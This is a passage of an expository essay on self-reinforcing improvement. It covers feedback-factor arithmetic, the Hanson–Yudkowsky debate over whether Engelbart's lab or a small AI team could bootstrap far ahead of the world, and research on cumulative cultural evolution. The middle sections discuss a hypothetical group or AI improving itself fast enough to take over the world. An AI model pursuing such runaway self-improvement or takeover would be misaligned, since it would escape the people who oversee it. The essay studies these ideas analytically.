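The total is very sensitive to *k* when *k* is close to 1. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 5 points to the total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 100. It is also hard to tell early on whether the total will level off. After two rounds, a team with a *k* of 0.9 has gained 19 points and a team with a *k* of 1.1 has gained 21, but the first team's total will never pass 100, while the second's will grow without limit.

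Stopping early can also hide most of the benefit. With a *k* of 0.9, a team whose money runs out after three rounds has gained about 27 of its possible 100 points. The formula assumes that *k* stays the same, which is unlikely if people take the quickest gains first, as Engelbart advised.

### When ability sets the pace

The series follows the consequences of a single first gain. But a team of researchers doesn't stop working when its last improvement leads to nothing. To describe people who keep working, we can make the speed of improvement depend on their present ability:

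d*I*/d*t* = *a* · *I*^*r*

Here *I* is ability, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast it grows. The constant *a* sets the starting speed, and *r* is the returns exponent. If *r* is 1, a team that becomes twice as able also improves twice as fast. If *r* is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and if *r* is 1.5, about 2.8 times.

Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1 a year, so that at first the team gains ability at a rate of a tenth of its starting level each year. The solutions are

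- for *r* = 0.5: *I* = (1 + 0.05*t*)²
- for *r* = 1: *I* = e^(0.1*t*)
- for *r* = 1.5: *I* = 1 / (1 − 0.05*t*)².

| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Ability keeps growing in all three cases, so an *r* below 1 does not halt progress as a *k* below 1 does. The cases differ in how long each doubling takes. When *r* is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 8 years and the second about 12. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes about 7 years. When *r* is 1.5, the first takes 5.9 years and the second 4.1, and each one after that takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. These times form a shrinking series like the one for *k* and add up to 20 years, so in the equation ability doubles infinitely many times before year 20.

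No real ability becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before ability reaches that point. The researchers may run out of electricity, or have to wait a week for an experiment that nobody can speed up. The equation doesn't include such limits, so we can't use it to predict whether they will take effect when ability is 4 or 400. An *r* above 1 means only that progress speeds up for as long as the equation holds.

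The value of *r* also depends on how we measure ability. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so anyone who claims to know *r* has to say what they measured. Suppose the number of problems a team can solve doubles every seven years, which makes *r* equal to 1. If we record the logarithm of that number instead, the same history becomes a straight line, and *r* is 0.

### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

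In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, began a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a small group could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and continue in a rapid burst until they could more or less take over the world. He asked readers what would convince them that such a plan was reasonable.

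The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart never talked of taking over the world, but he understood before almost anyone else that computer tools could improve each other. He also knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Hanson thought that if tools could take off in this way, Engelbart's laboratory should have had a good chance.

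In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson notes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed. The team's tools didn't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thinks a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

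Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, meaning that they did too little to improve the process of improving them. He compared them to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster. Running such a compiler on itself produces a faster compiler, but the new one makes the same translations, so running it on itself again makes it no faster.

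He also considered a compiler that never has time to try every improvement it could make. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it can try a few more next time, and its total gain might rise to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and level off at 25. This is the series above with a first gain of 20 and a *k* of 0.2.

Yudkowsky then argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could help with, because moving text around is more visible than coming up with a good argument. If Engelbart thought that struggling with the typewriter took up ten times as much of the work as it really did, an expected gain of 20 per cent would turn out to be 2 per cent. The same mistake would make his hopes for further gains even less realistic, because inventing a better tool probably depends more on hidden thinking than typing a report does.

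Even a large gain would have helped the laboratory only with the progress it made itself, and it relied on outsiders for its computers and most of its knowledge of programming. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a group makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. If *k* would be 0.8 for a group that did everything itself, it would be 0.008 for a group that made 1 per cent of its progress, and a first gain of 10 points would grow to only 10.08.

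Yudkowsky offered these figures as illustrations and had not measured any of them. When he later put the advantage of using a computer at about 10 per cent, Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern office workers were only 10 per cent more productive than those with 1950s tools, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to be generous, and that what counted was the part of the gain that people could reinvest in better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse, since some good programmers still preferred old text editors that hardly need one.

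That is a fair point about the mouse, but it is less convincing for programming languages and screens, which programmers use all day to make other programs. The history of one laboratory can't settle the matter either. A low *k* would explain why the laboratory never pulled ahead, but so would a higher *k* with too few rounds before the money ran out.

### Whether computing as a whole did it

Several readers of the blog objected that Engelbart's plan had worked, but outside his laboratory. One pointed out that nobody could place two billion transistors on a new chip without using existing chips. Another was not surprised that most of the innovation came from other people, since Engelbart was one of many computer scientists.

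If the whole computing industry is the unit, Yudkowsky's point about outside help no longer applies, because almost all the progress that computing uses then comes from inside the unit. A better chip designed at one company can speed up a program written at another, and engineers at a third can use that program to design the next chip. This fits the definition of bootstrapping well, and much the same process led from tallies to Babbage's engine.

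But it doesn't follow that *k* was above 1. As another reader observed, tools like the mouse don't write new software on their own. Each new generation of computers also needed factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled work. The industry hired more engineers as it grew, so part of its progress came from additional people rather than better tools. To estimate *k*, we would have to separate the effects of people and tools, which we can't do from chip speed alone.

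Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was improving extremely fast compared with the rest of nature, but asked whether one small part of humanity could improve extremely fast compared with everyone else. Engelbart's laboratory is evidence about that question, while the computer industry is evidence about whether gains can produce further gains at all. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could do all the thinking might succeed where the laboratory had failed. Hanson saw no reason to expect this of a small team of AI systems if it was unreasonable to expect it of a team of people with tools.

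### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the underlying issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A thinker invests work in better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains. These allow more or better thinking, which the thinker can invest again. The return is how much improvement each investment produces. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with AI, but one can also ask how much a year spent learning statistics improves a scientist's thinking.

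He explained *k* with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the level of neutrons rose and then settled, until *k* passed 1. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

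That makes fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times, from a *k* of only 1.0006. Each doubling took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from atoms that broke up some time after the first split. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes.

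Yudkowsky warned that minds need not behave like uranium, and used the reactor only to introduce three possibilities.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Each further improvement may take exponentially more work, so that the return on an amount of work *w* is only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that return along with the original work raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

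In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people reinvested their gains. In this view, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI would speed up growth gradually because no single system would contribute more than a small share of the total.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short. The argument for it is that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to make their brains larger or faster. A machine that could improve its own basic workings might therefore advance much faster than humanity has.

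The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thought the key issue was whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. An equal increase would mean *k* is exactly 1. Yudkowsky had argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that a process applied to itself should either flatten out or explode, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. The arithmetic gives this some support, since only a narrow range of values for *k* and *r* near 1 produces steady growth. But the world economy has stayed in that range for a long time, so either this is an unlikely coincidence or something keeps growth there. Delays and shortages could do so by slowing whichever part of the economy grows faster than the rest.

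Yudkowsky did not claim to know the returns. He proposed that people on each side write down the curve they believe in and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. For human culture, such a curve would have to include the time people take to learn from each other. An improved method helps with the next invention only after somebody else masters it, which can take years. If nobody does, the gain is lost when the inventor dies.

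## How improvements are kept and added to across generations

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use bows to show how much it matters whether others learn an inventor's improvements. Bows vary in length, thickness, taper and curve, so tinkering with a fairly good bow is much easier than designing one from nothing. A person may spend a lifetime improving their bow, but if their children can't learn from them, the children start again from the same poor first guess. People who can learn from others start with a good bow and spend their lives improving it.

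The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland seem to have lost several inventions almost at once. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in its streams. People remembered the missing tools but could not recreate them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. Their later kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, unlike the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they learned to make them from the visitors rather than from memory.

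Losses also limit a tradition that passes on most of what it knows. Suppose each generation invents 10 useful techniques and hands on a fraction *f* of its whole stock. The stock *S* stops growing when

*S* = *fS* + 10, so *S* = 10 / (1 − *f*).

If each generation adds 10 techniques and hands on half of what it knows, the stock levels off at 20 techniques. If it hands on 90 per cent, the stock levels off at 100, and at 95 per cent it levels off at 200. Halving the losses therefore raises the stock as much as doubling the rate of invention. The series is the same as the one for the feedback factor, with the fraction handed on in place of *k*. It assumes that people copy good and bad techniques alike, and much of the research on the ratchet is about what happens when they don't.

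### What the learner takes from others

*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) uses stone flakes to explain why some traditions never improve. Suppose an early human discovers that striking two rocks together makes a sharp flake. Companions who spend time nearby come across the same rocks, and some make the same discovery themselves. In this process, called local enhancement, the activity of experienced individuals brings others to the right place, but each learns the skill from scratch.

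Local enhancement can keep flake-making going indefinitely, because a group that uses flakes will spend more time near suitable stone. But if a talented member finds a better way to strike, the others will still discover only the ordinary way on their own, and the improvement will be lost when that member dies. With observational learning, they can watch the better strike, copy it and then improve on it.

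The learner must also retain the method until somebody learns it from them. A young flake-maker who forgets a better way to strike the stone, or slips back into an easier one, can't pass on the improvement any more than someone who never saw it.

Intelligence and group living don't seem to be enough for observational learning. Capuchin monkeys use tools in the wild and have plenty of chances to watch each other, yet laboratory tests found no sign that they learn by watching. Boyd and Richerson caution that researchers may have missed some cases because they usually accept observational learning only after ruling out every other explanation.

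The claim that only observational learning allows culture to accumulate is too strong, because people can also learn from an object itself, as an apprentice does by taking a lock apart. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment in basket-making, points out that someone who finds a discarded tool beside scraps of food may work out what it was for and how its maker built it. This becomes harder as tools become more complicated. Someone can see how a basket was woven by looking at it, but can't see how hot a smith made a steel blade before cooling it.

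### When a tradition counts as cumulative

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, found that researchers used the term in several different senses. They proposed four core criteria:

1. Somebody changes a behaviour or an artefact, or comes up with a new one.
2. Others acquire the change by social learning.
3. The change improves performance.
4. These steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

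Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs that researchers have left out. This gives them a new food, but nobody has seen meerkats improve on the habit, so it doesn't meet the fourth criterion.

Homing pigeons meet all four. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five "generations". These chains of birds ended up flying shorter routes than single birds or unchanging pairs that had flown just as often.

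The pigeons had a ratchet, but they weren't bootstrapping. A shorter route gets a bird home sooner without making it any better at finding short routes, and no route can be shorter than a straight line. Mesoudi and Thornton list five further features, which researchers had found only in human culture at the time of their review:

| Further feature | Example |
|--|--|
| Improvements depend on earlier ones | Successive partial solutions to a problem in mathematics |
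| A tradition branches | Bows and spear-throwers as two ways of launching a projectile |
| Traditions combine | Patents that join two or more earlier inventions |
| An invention finds a new use | Iron hinges from cathedral doors on ships' rudders |
| An invention creates a demand for others | Cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop better tyres |

The first and third features come closest to bootstrapping, because people use existing inventions to make new ones. Boyd and Richerson's definition of cumulative culture requires a result that no individual could have invented alone, but none of the four core criteria does. An experiment can therefore show cumulative culture in one sense but not the other.

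### Whether people must understand what they improve

In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. According to Boyd and colleagues, their versions were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, then found that the hidden plates kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from. Hunters improved the design over the next fifty years.

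Maxime Derex and three colleagues (2019) tested in Lille whether a design can improve like this while people's understanding of it stays the same. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible designs. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while a weight high on the forward side gives it a better start, so the fastest design is a compromise between the two.

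Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|--|--|--|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
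| Average score for understanding, out of 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the wheels gained roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement over four handovers. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels noticeably faster. People who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse. They may have tried only the sort of wheel that should have been fast according to the theory.

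A team in Lyon suspected that the test was the reason scores for understanding had not risen in Lille. For each pair, people could answer "no difference", which was never correct, as the team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Anyone who assumed that all three answers were equally common would get about a third of the questions wrong. The team repeated the experiment with new tests without this option, and found that understanding rose along with speed. The extra option should have lowered scores at every position in the chain, so it doesn't fully explain why they didn't rise in Lille, but it could have hidden a small rise.

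Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. They rated the written theories from 0 to 4 and found that the theories improved over the first four generations and that better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. They concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

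The better theories may not have produced the faster wheels, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can earn a good mark just by describing where its weights are. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task reveals much about early humans, because the participants had studied physics at school and moved the weights by computer rather than by hand.

The Lille experiment still gives good reason to think that designs can improve faster than understanding when people can see which design scores better. But participants did use some reasoning, since they didn't choose at random from the 20,736 designs and tended to put the weights where they were likely to help.

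Understanding also becomes more valuable when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of a craftsman whose usual materials are no longer available. A bow-maker who glues sinew to the back of a bow only because everyone else does won't know what to do if the glue fails in a damp climate. One who knows that the sinew stops the wood from breaking as it stretches can look for another way to attach it. The Inuit lashed the sinew on, though nobody knows whether they worked this out or found it by trial and error.

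### Choosing whom to copy

*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) studied how the choice of teacher affects what a population retains. Participants had to put six pictures into a hidden correct order. They could compare two pictures at a time, and the computer swapped them if they were the wrong way round. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons. Programmers call this a sorting problem and have many methods for solving it.

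The experiment involved 3,450 people in 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations. The first generation worked alone, and later participants learned from up to three people in the previous generation. They could see how well each possible teacher had done before choosing, but only in half of the populations.

Most people with a recognisable method used one of two:

- Selection sort compares the first position with each of the other five, then the second with each of the remaining four, and so on. It always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons.
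- Gnome sort compares neighbours. Whenever two pictures swap, the user follows the one that moved back along the row until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off. If the pictures happen to be in order already, this takes only five comparisons.

Gnome sort is usually quicker, but it is harder to explain and learn because each step depends on what happened in the last one.

| | Learners could see teachers' scores | Learners could not |
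|--|--|--|
| Method that came to dominate | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |
| Average score in the last four generations | 0.51 | 0.43 |

People who worked alone in the first generation scored 0.33 on average, where 1 was the best possible score. Even with an excellent teacher, about 65 per cent of learners did not reach a high score. Gnome sort, a sorting method, was still passed on despite these failures because so many people chose to learn from those who used it.

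However, 20 of the 150 people in the first generation had already found gnome sort on their own, so the populations spread a rare discovery rather than producing something no individual could. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 rounds, the same number that four generations had in total. They did worse than the populations that could choose good teachers, but better than those that could not.

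### How many learners a skill needs

If most copies of a skill are worse than the original, its survival may depend on how many people try to learn it. Henrich (2004) modeled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary because of mistakes, lucky guesses and experiments, so occasionally one is better than the original. β measures how widely they vary.

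The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be. With the curve Henrich chose for the spread of results, the best of *N* copies lies on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the most common one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common copy lies α below the old master. Combining the two gives the change in skill from one generation to the next:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

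Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at

*N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The table sets β to 1 and compares three skills. The larger α is, the harder the skill is to copy.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill steady | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|--|--|--|--|
| 6 | about 226 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
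| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

Each extra point of α/β multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, the two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while the hardest declines until it is simple enough for 800 learners to maintain.

Variation helps in this model even though most of it is mistakes, because learners ignore the bad copies and follow the best one. Ashby's machine also depended on random possibilities and a way of selecting among them. In this model, people select by deciding whom to copy.

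Learners can't always find the most skilled person in the population, and many learn mainly from their parents. Henrich allowed for this by assuming that they copy the most skilled person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in average skill is then multiplied by *p*, so if *p* is 0.2, skills improve or decay at a fifth of the speed. The number of learners needed to keep skills from decaying stays the same. If *p* is 0, average skill doesn't change.

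Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real craft, and hoped that experiments in making ancient tools might provide them. Without these figures, the model shows that a population can be too small to keep a skill, but not how small that is for fishing nets or canoes.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, according to Henrich. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

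At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich suggests that isolation left too few learners to maintain the harder skills but enough to maintain the easier ones. He calculates that each craft had about 800 learners, from an estimated Tasmanian population of 4,000 at European contact, excluding children, older people and the sex that didn't practise the craft.

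Other researchers argued that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. On this view, grease may have kept them warmer than clothing, and seals may have been better food than fish. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted many of the same kinds of animals in a similarly cold and windy climate. The Fuegians fished, sewed clothes and made bone-tipped arrows, which took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was also at least twice as large, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation, but comparing two places can't isolate the effect of population size.

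According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations maintain very complex technologies. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) then disputed the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. If people copy only their parents, or only what most others do, the effect of population size disappears.

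Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already covered copying from parents, and that real learners copy both their parents and highly skilled people. Among Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, people first learn from their parents and may later learn from great hunters. This answers the criticism of the model well, but the reply left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

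The Tasmanian evidence is less clear than it first appears. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that Tasmanians were making more complex things, including clothes and canoes, after they lost simple bone tools. Henrich counted fishing among the likely losses because fish bones disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago, but he acknowledged the suggestion that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs.

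Comparisons of other societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. It also cites a count by Collard's group in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

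Henrich and colleagues object that such tests use census counts, while the theory is about how many people share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute until somebody measures that contact. The result may also depend on how researchers define a complex tool. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) changed the definition of complexity in models like these and found that population size mattered much less.

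Experimental results are also mixed. Several experiments have found that larger groups accumulate more improvements. But in the study that cites the Tasmanian review, paper planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memory.

The Polar Inuit provide better evidence than the Tasmanians that an isolated group can lose tools it still needs. They started using their lost tools again as soon as they could, so they hadn't stopped wanting them. But a single epidemic killed the people who knew the skills, so their case doesn't show the slow decline that Henrich's model predicts.

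### Animal cultures and open-endedness

Two experiments in 2024 showed that other animals can learn from each other what they fail to discover alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box of sugar that took two steps to open, with no reward for the first. No bee opened it on its own, even with up to 24 days to try. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step. But about a third of the untrained bees that watched these demonstrators learned both steps without the extra reward.

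In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that required several actions in the right order. None opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to open it, and 14 others learned the skill.

These results weaken the claim that only people can learn from others what they could not invent themselves. In both cases, though, humans supplied the solution, and no bee or chimpanzee improved on it. The experiments show that a difficult skill can spread, but a cultural ratchet also requires learners to improve what they learn.

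In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude that other species also have faithful transmission and cumulative change. They argue that human culture differs in having no apparent limit to what it can come to include. For example, pigeons can shorten a route until it is straight, but people can go on to invent maps, railways and aircraft.

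*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes between two ways of improving technology. People can refine a tool without changing the natural phenomena it relies on, as when they change the taper of a bow. They can also put a new phenomenon to use, as when they replace the spring of the bow with exploding gunpowder. The paper attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to the second.

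Most laboratory experiments set tasks that have a best answer. In the Lille experiment, for example, the wheel had a top speed, and participants couldn't add a motor to it. Such experiments can show how people approach a known optimum, but not how they find new problems and new means of solving them, which bootstrapping also requires.

### How a population differs from one reasoner

Engelbart's researchers were meant to direct their own bootstrapping, but a population can improve its tools without anyone in charge of the whole process. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology*, "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." For example, each hunter wants a bow that shoots further and copies someone whose bow does. The next generation inherits the result of thousands of such choices, though perhaps none of the hunters intended to improve bows in general.

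Improvement across generations is usually slower than one person's reasoning. A bow-maker can test several designs in a month, but a change that has to spread from person to person may take generations. In the eighteenth century, North American blacksmiths gave the axe a heavier, flatter back, which made it easier to swing accurately and useful as a hammer. Boyd and colleagues estimate that even this small change took at least a century to arise and spread. Cultural change is still fast compared with biological change. In a sample of 573 archaeological cases, the dimensions of pots, spear points and houses changed about fifty times faster per generation than those of bones and teeth in the fossil record.

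A population can keep a useful practice without anyone understanding it, though a person who understands a tool can drop a useless part at once or apply the same principle elsewhere. In Fiji, food taboos reduce poisoning by stopping pregnant women from eating several kinds of fish that may contain toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. But people who trust tradition this much can also pass on mistakes, particularly when the harm is hard to notice.

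People reason within traditions that no one planned. Medieval shipwrights in the Baltic probably made the modern kind of rudder by combining a fixed steering oar with iron hinges developed for castle doors. Someone must have seen that a hinge could hold a rudder, but could not have foreseen the later changes to ships. The first large ships with the new rudder were hard to handle because it sat in the turbulent water behind a rounded stern. Shipwrights took several more centuries to reshape the stern and add the masts and sails that made the rudder work well.

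## How cumulative culture got started in human evolution

The shipwrights who hung a steering oar on castle hinges had learned about both from other people, but their remote ancestors had no such inheritance to learn from. A brain that is good at learning from others takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and it is most worth that energy when there are already many inherited skills to learn. But those skills build up only if people can already learn from each other well. This start-up problem resembles Spinoza's puzzle that making a hammer requires another hammer.

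### Why the first social learners gain so little

Boyd and Richerson studied the problem in 1996 with two mathematical models. In the simpler one, people either have a useful skill or lack it. Most of them can only try to find it on their own. A few can also learn socially, so they first observe some members of the previous generation. If anybody they observe has the skill, they copy it, and otherwise they try to find it alone like everyone else. Natural selection favours these few when

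(1 − (1 − δ)^n) × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

The symbols mean:

- δ: the chance that someone finds the skill alone.
- n: the number of people a social learner observes.
- γ: the chance, in each generation, that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless.
- D: how much the skill adds to fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring.
- C_I and C_S: the costs of learning the skill individually and socially.
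- K: the fixed cost of being able to learn socially, such as extra brain tissue.

The left side begins with the chance that at least one of the n people has the skill, multiplied by the chance that the skill still works. The square brackets contain the benefit of copying. D is multiplied by 1 − δ because copying adds nothing for someone who would have found the skill anyway.

Suppose social learners observe ten people, the environment changes in one generation in ten, the skill is worth 1, and both ways of learning are equally demanding.

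| Chance of finding the skill alone (δ) | Chance that at least one of ten people has it | Benefit of social learning when rare |
|--|--|--|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 0.09 |

If people discover a skill on their own one time in ten, the ability to learn from others spreads even when its drawbacks are half as large as the skill's benefit. If they discover it one time in a thousand, the drawbacks must be less than a hundredth of the benefit. The skills that make cumulative culture so valuable are the ones nobody can discover alone, and these give the first social learners no benefit because there is nobody to copy them from.

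Social learning is much more useful once everybody does it. Suppose each learner observes only one person, people discover the skill on their own one time in a hundred, and the environment changes once in a hundred generations. The first social learner has a 1 per cent chance of observing someone skilled, so the benefit is about 0.01. In a population of social learners, the skill builds up between changes until, on average, about half the people have it, and the benefit rises to about 0.49. If the ability to learn socially reduced fitness by 0.1, it would therefore survive easily once it was common, but it could never become common in the first place.

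Boyd and Richerson call this gap an "adaptive valley". Natural selection can't favour an ability for benefits that will only reach descendants thousands of years later. They think this explains why simple traditions are widespread among animals while cumulative culture is rare. A young monkey needs hardly any special ability to follow its mother to food, and what it learns that way it could have found out for itself.

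In this model nobody can improve the skill, so Boyd and Richerson built another in which behaviour varies continuously, like the time someone soaks a poisonous root before eating it. People start from an inborn guess, which imitators adjust towards what they see someone else do. Everyone then uses their own experience to move a fraction *a* of the remaining distance towards the best value. Imitation can begin to spread only if

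(1 − γ)aH > C

Here H is people's average distance from the best value just after the environment changes, and C is how much the ability to imitate reduces fitness.

If *a* is 0.05, people who don't imitate cover 5 per cent of the distance in a lifetime. The first imitator begins where one of them finished and ends up just under 10 per cent of the way. If everyone imitates and the environment stays the same, people are 64 per cent of the way there after twenty generations. But the first imitator gets only the small early gain, so natural selection favours the ability at first only if that gain outweighs its disadvantages.

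Denton, Ram and Feldman (2023), in *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution*, extended the simpler model and found that the valley does not always exist. In very large populations where learners copy successful people, it exists only if each learner observes few enough others. That makes sense because someone who observes 500 people would almost certainly see a skill that one person in a hundred has. The valley also exists when learners observe more people if the population is limited in size, or if learners are also influenced by how common a behaviour is. Denton and colleagues found a further barrier. Even after everyone has become a social learner, average skill rises less if the population starts with no cumulative culture.

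### Larger brains and more to learn

Boyd and Richerson suggested that the ability to learn by observation first evolved for some other purpose. For example, early humans may have benefited from understanding what others believed and wanted, because it helped them predict what their companions would do. They could then have used the same ability to work out what a toolmaker was trying to achieve, so social learning would have required little further evolution. This is a reasonable explanation of how the ability could have spread before there was much culture to learn, but the models don't test it.

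Other researchers think genes and culture drove changes in each other, a process called gene-culture coevolution. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes the best-known example, the ability to digest milk as an adult, which evolved alongside herding in several separate populations. Henrich, who modelled the loss of skills in Tasmania, helped apply the idea to learning. As people accumulate useful knowledge, selection favours brains that can learn and store more of it, which lets people accumulate knowledge faster.

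*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli et al., 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, simulated this loop to see when it would start. Each simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals with small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from each other. Larger brains could hold more knowledge but raised an individual's risk of death, unless that individual had enough knowledge to make up for it. Groups with more knowledge could grow larger. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations, which is about five or six million years for humans.

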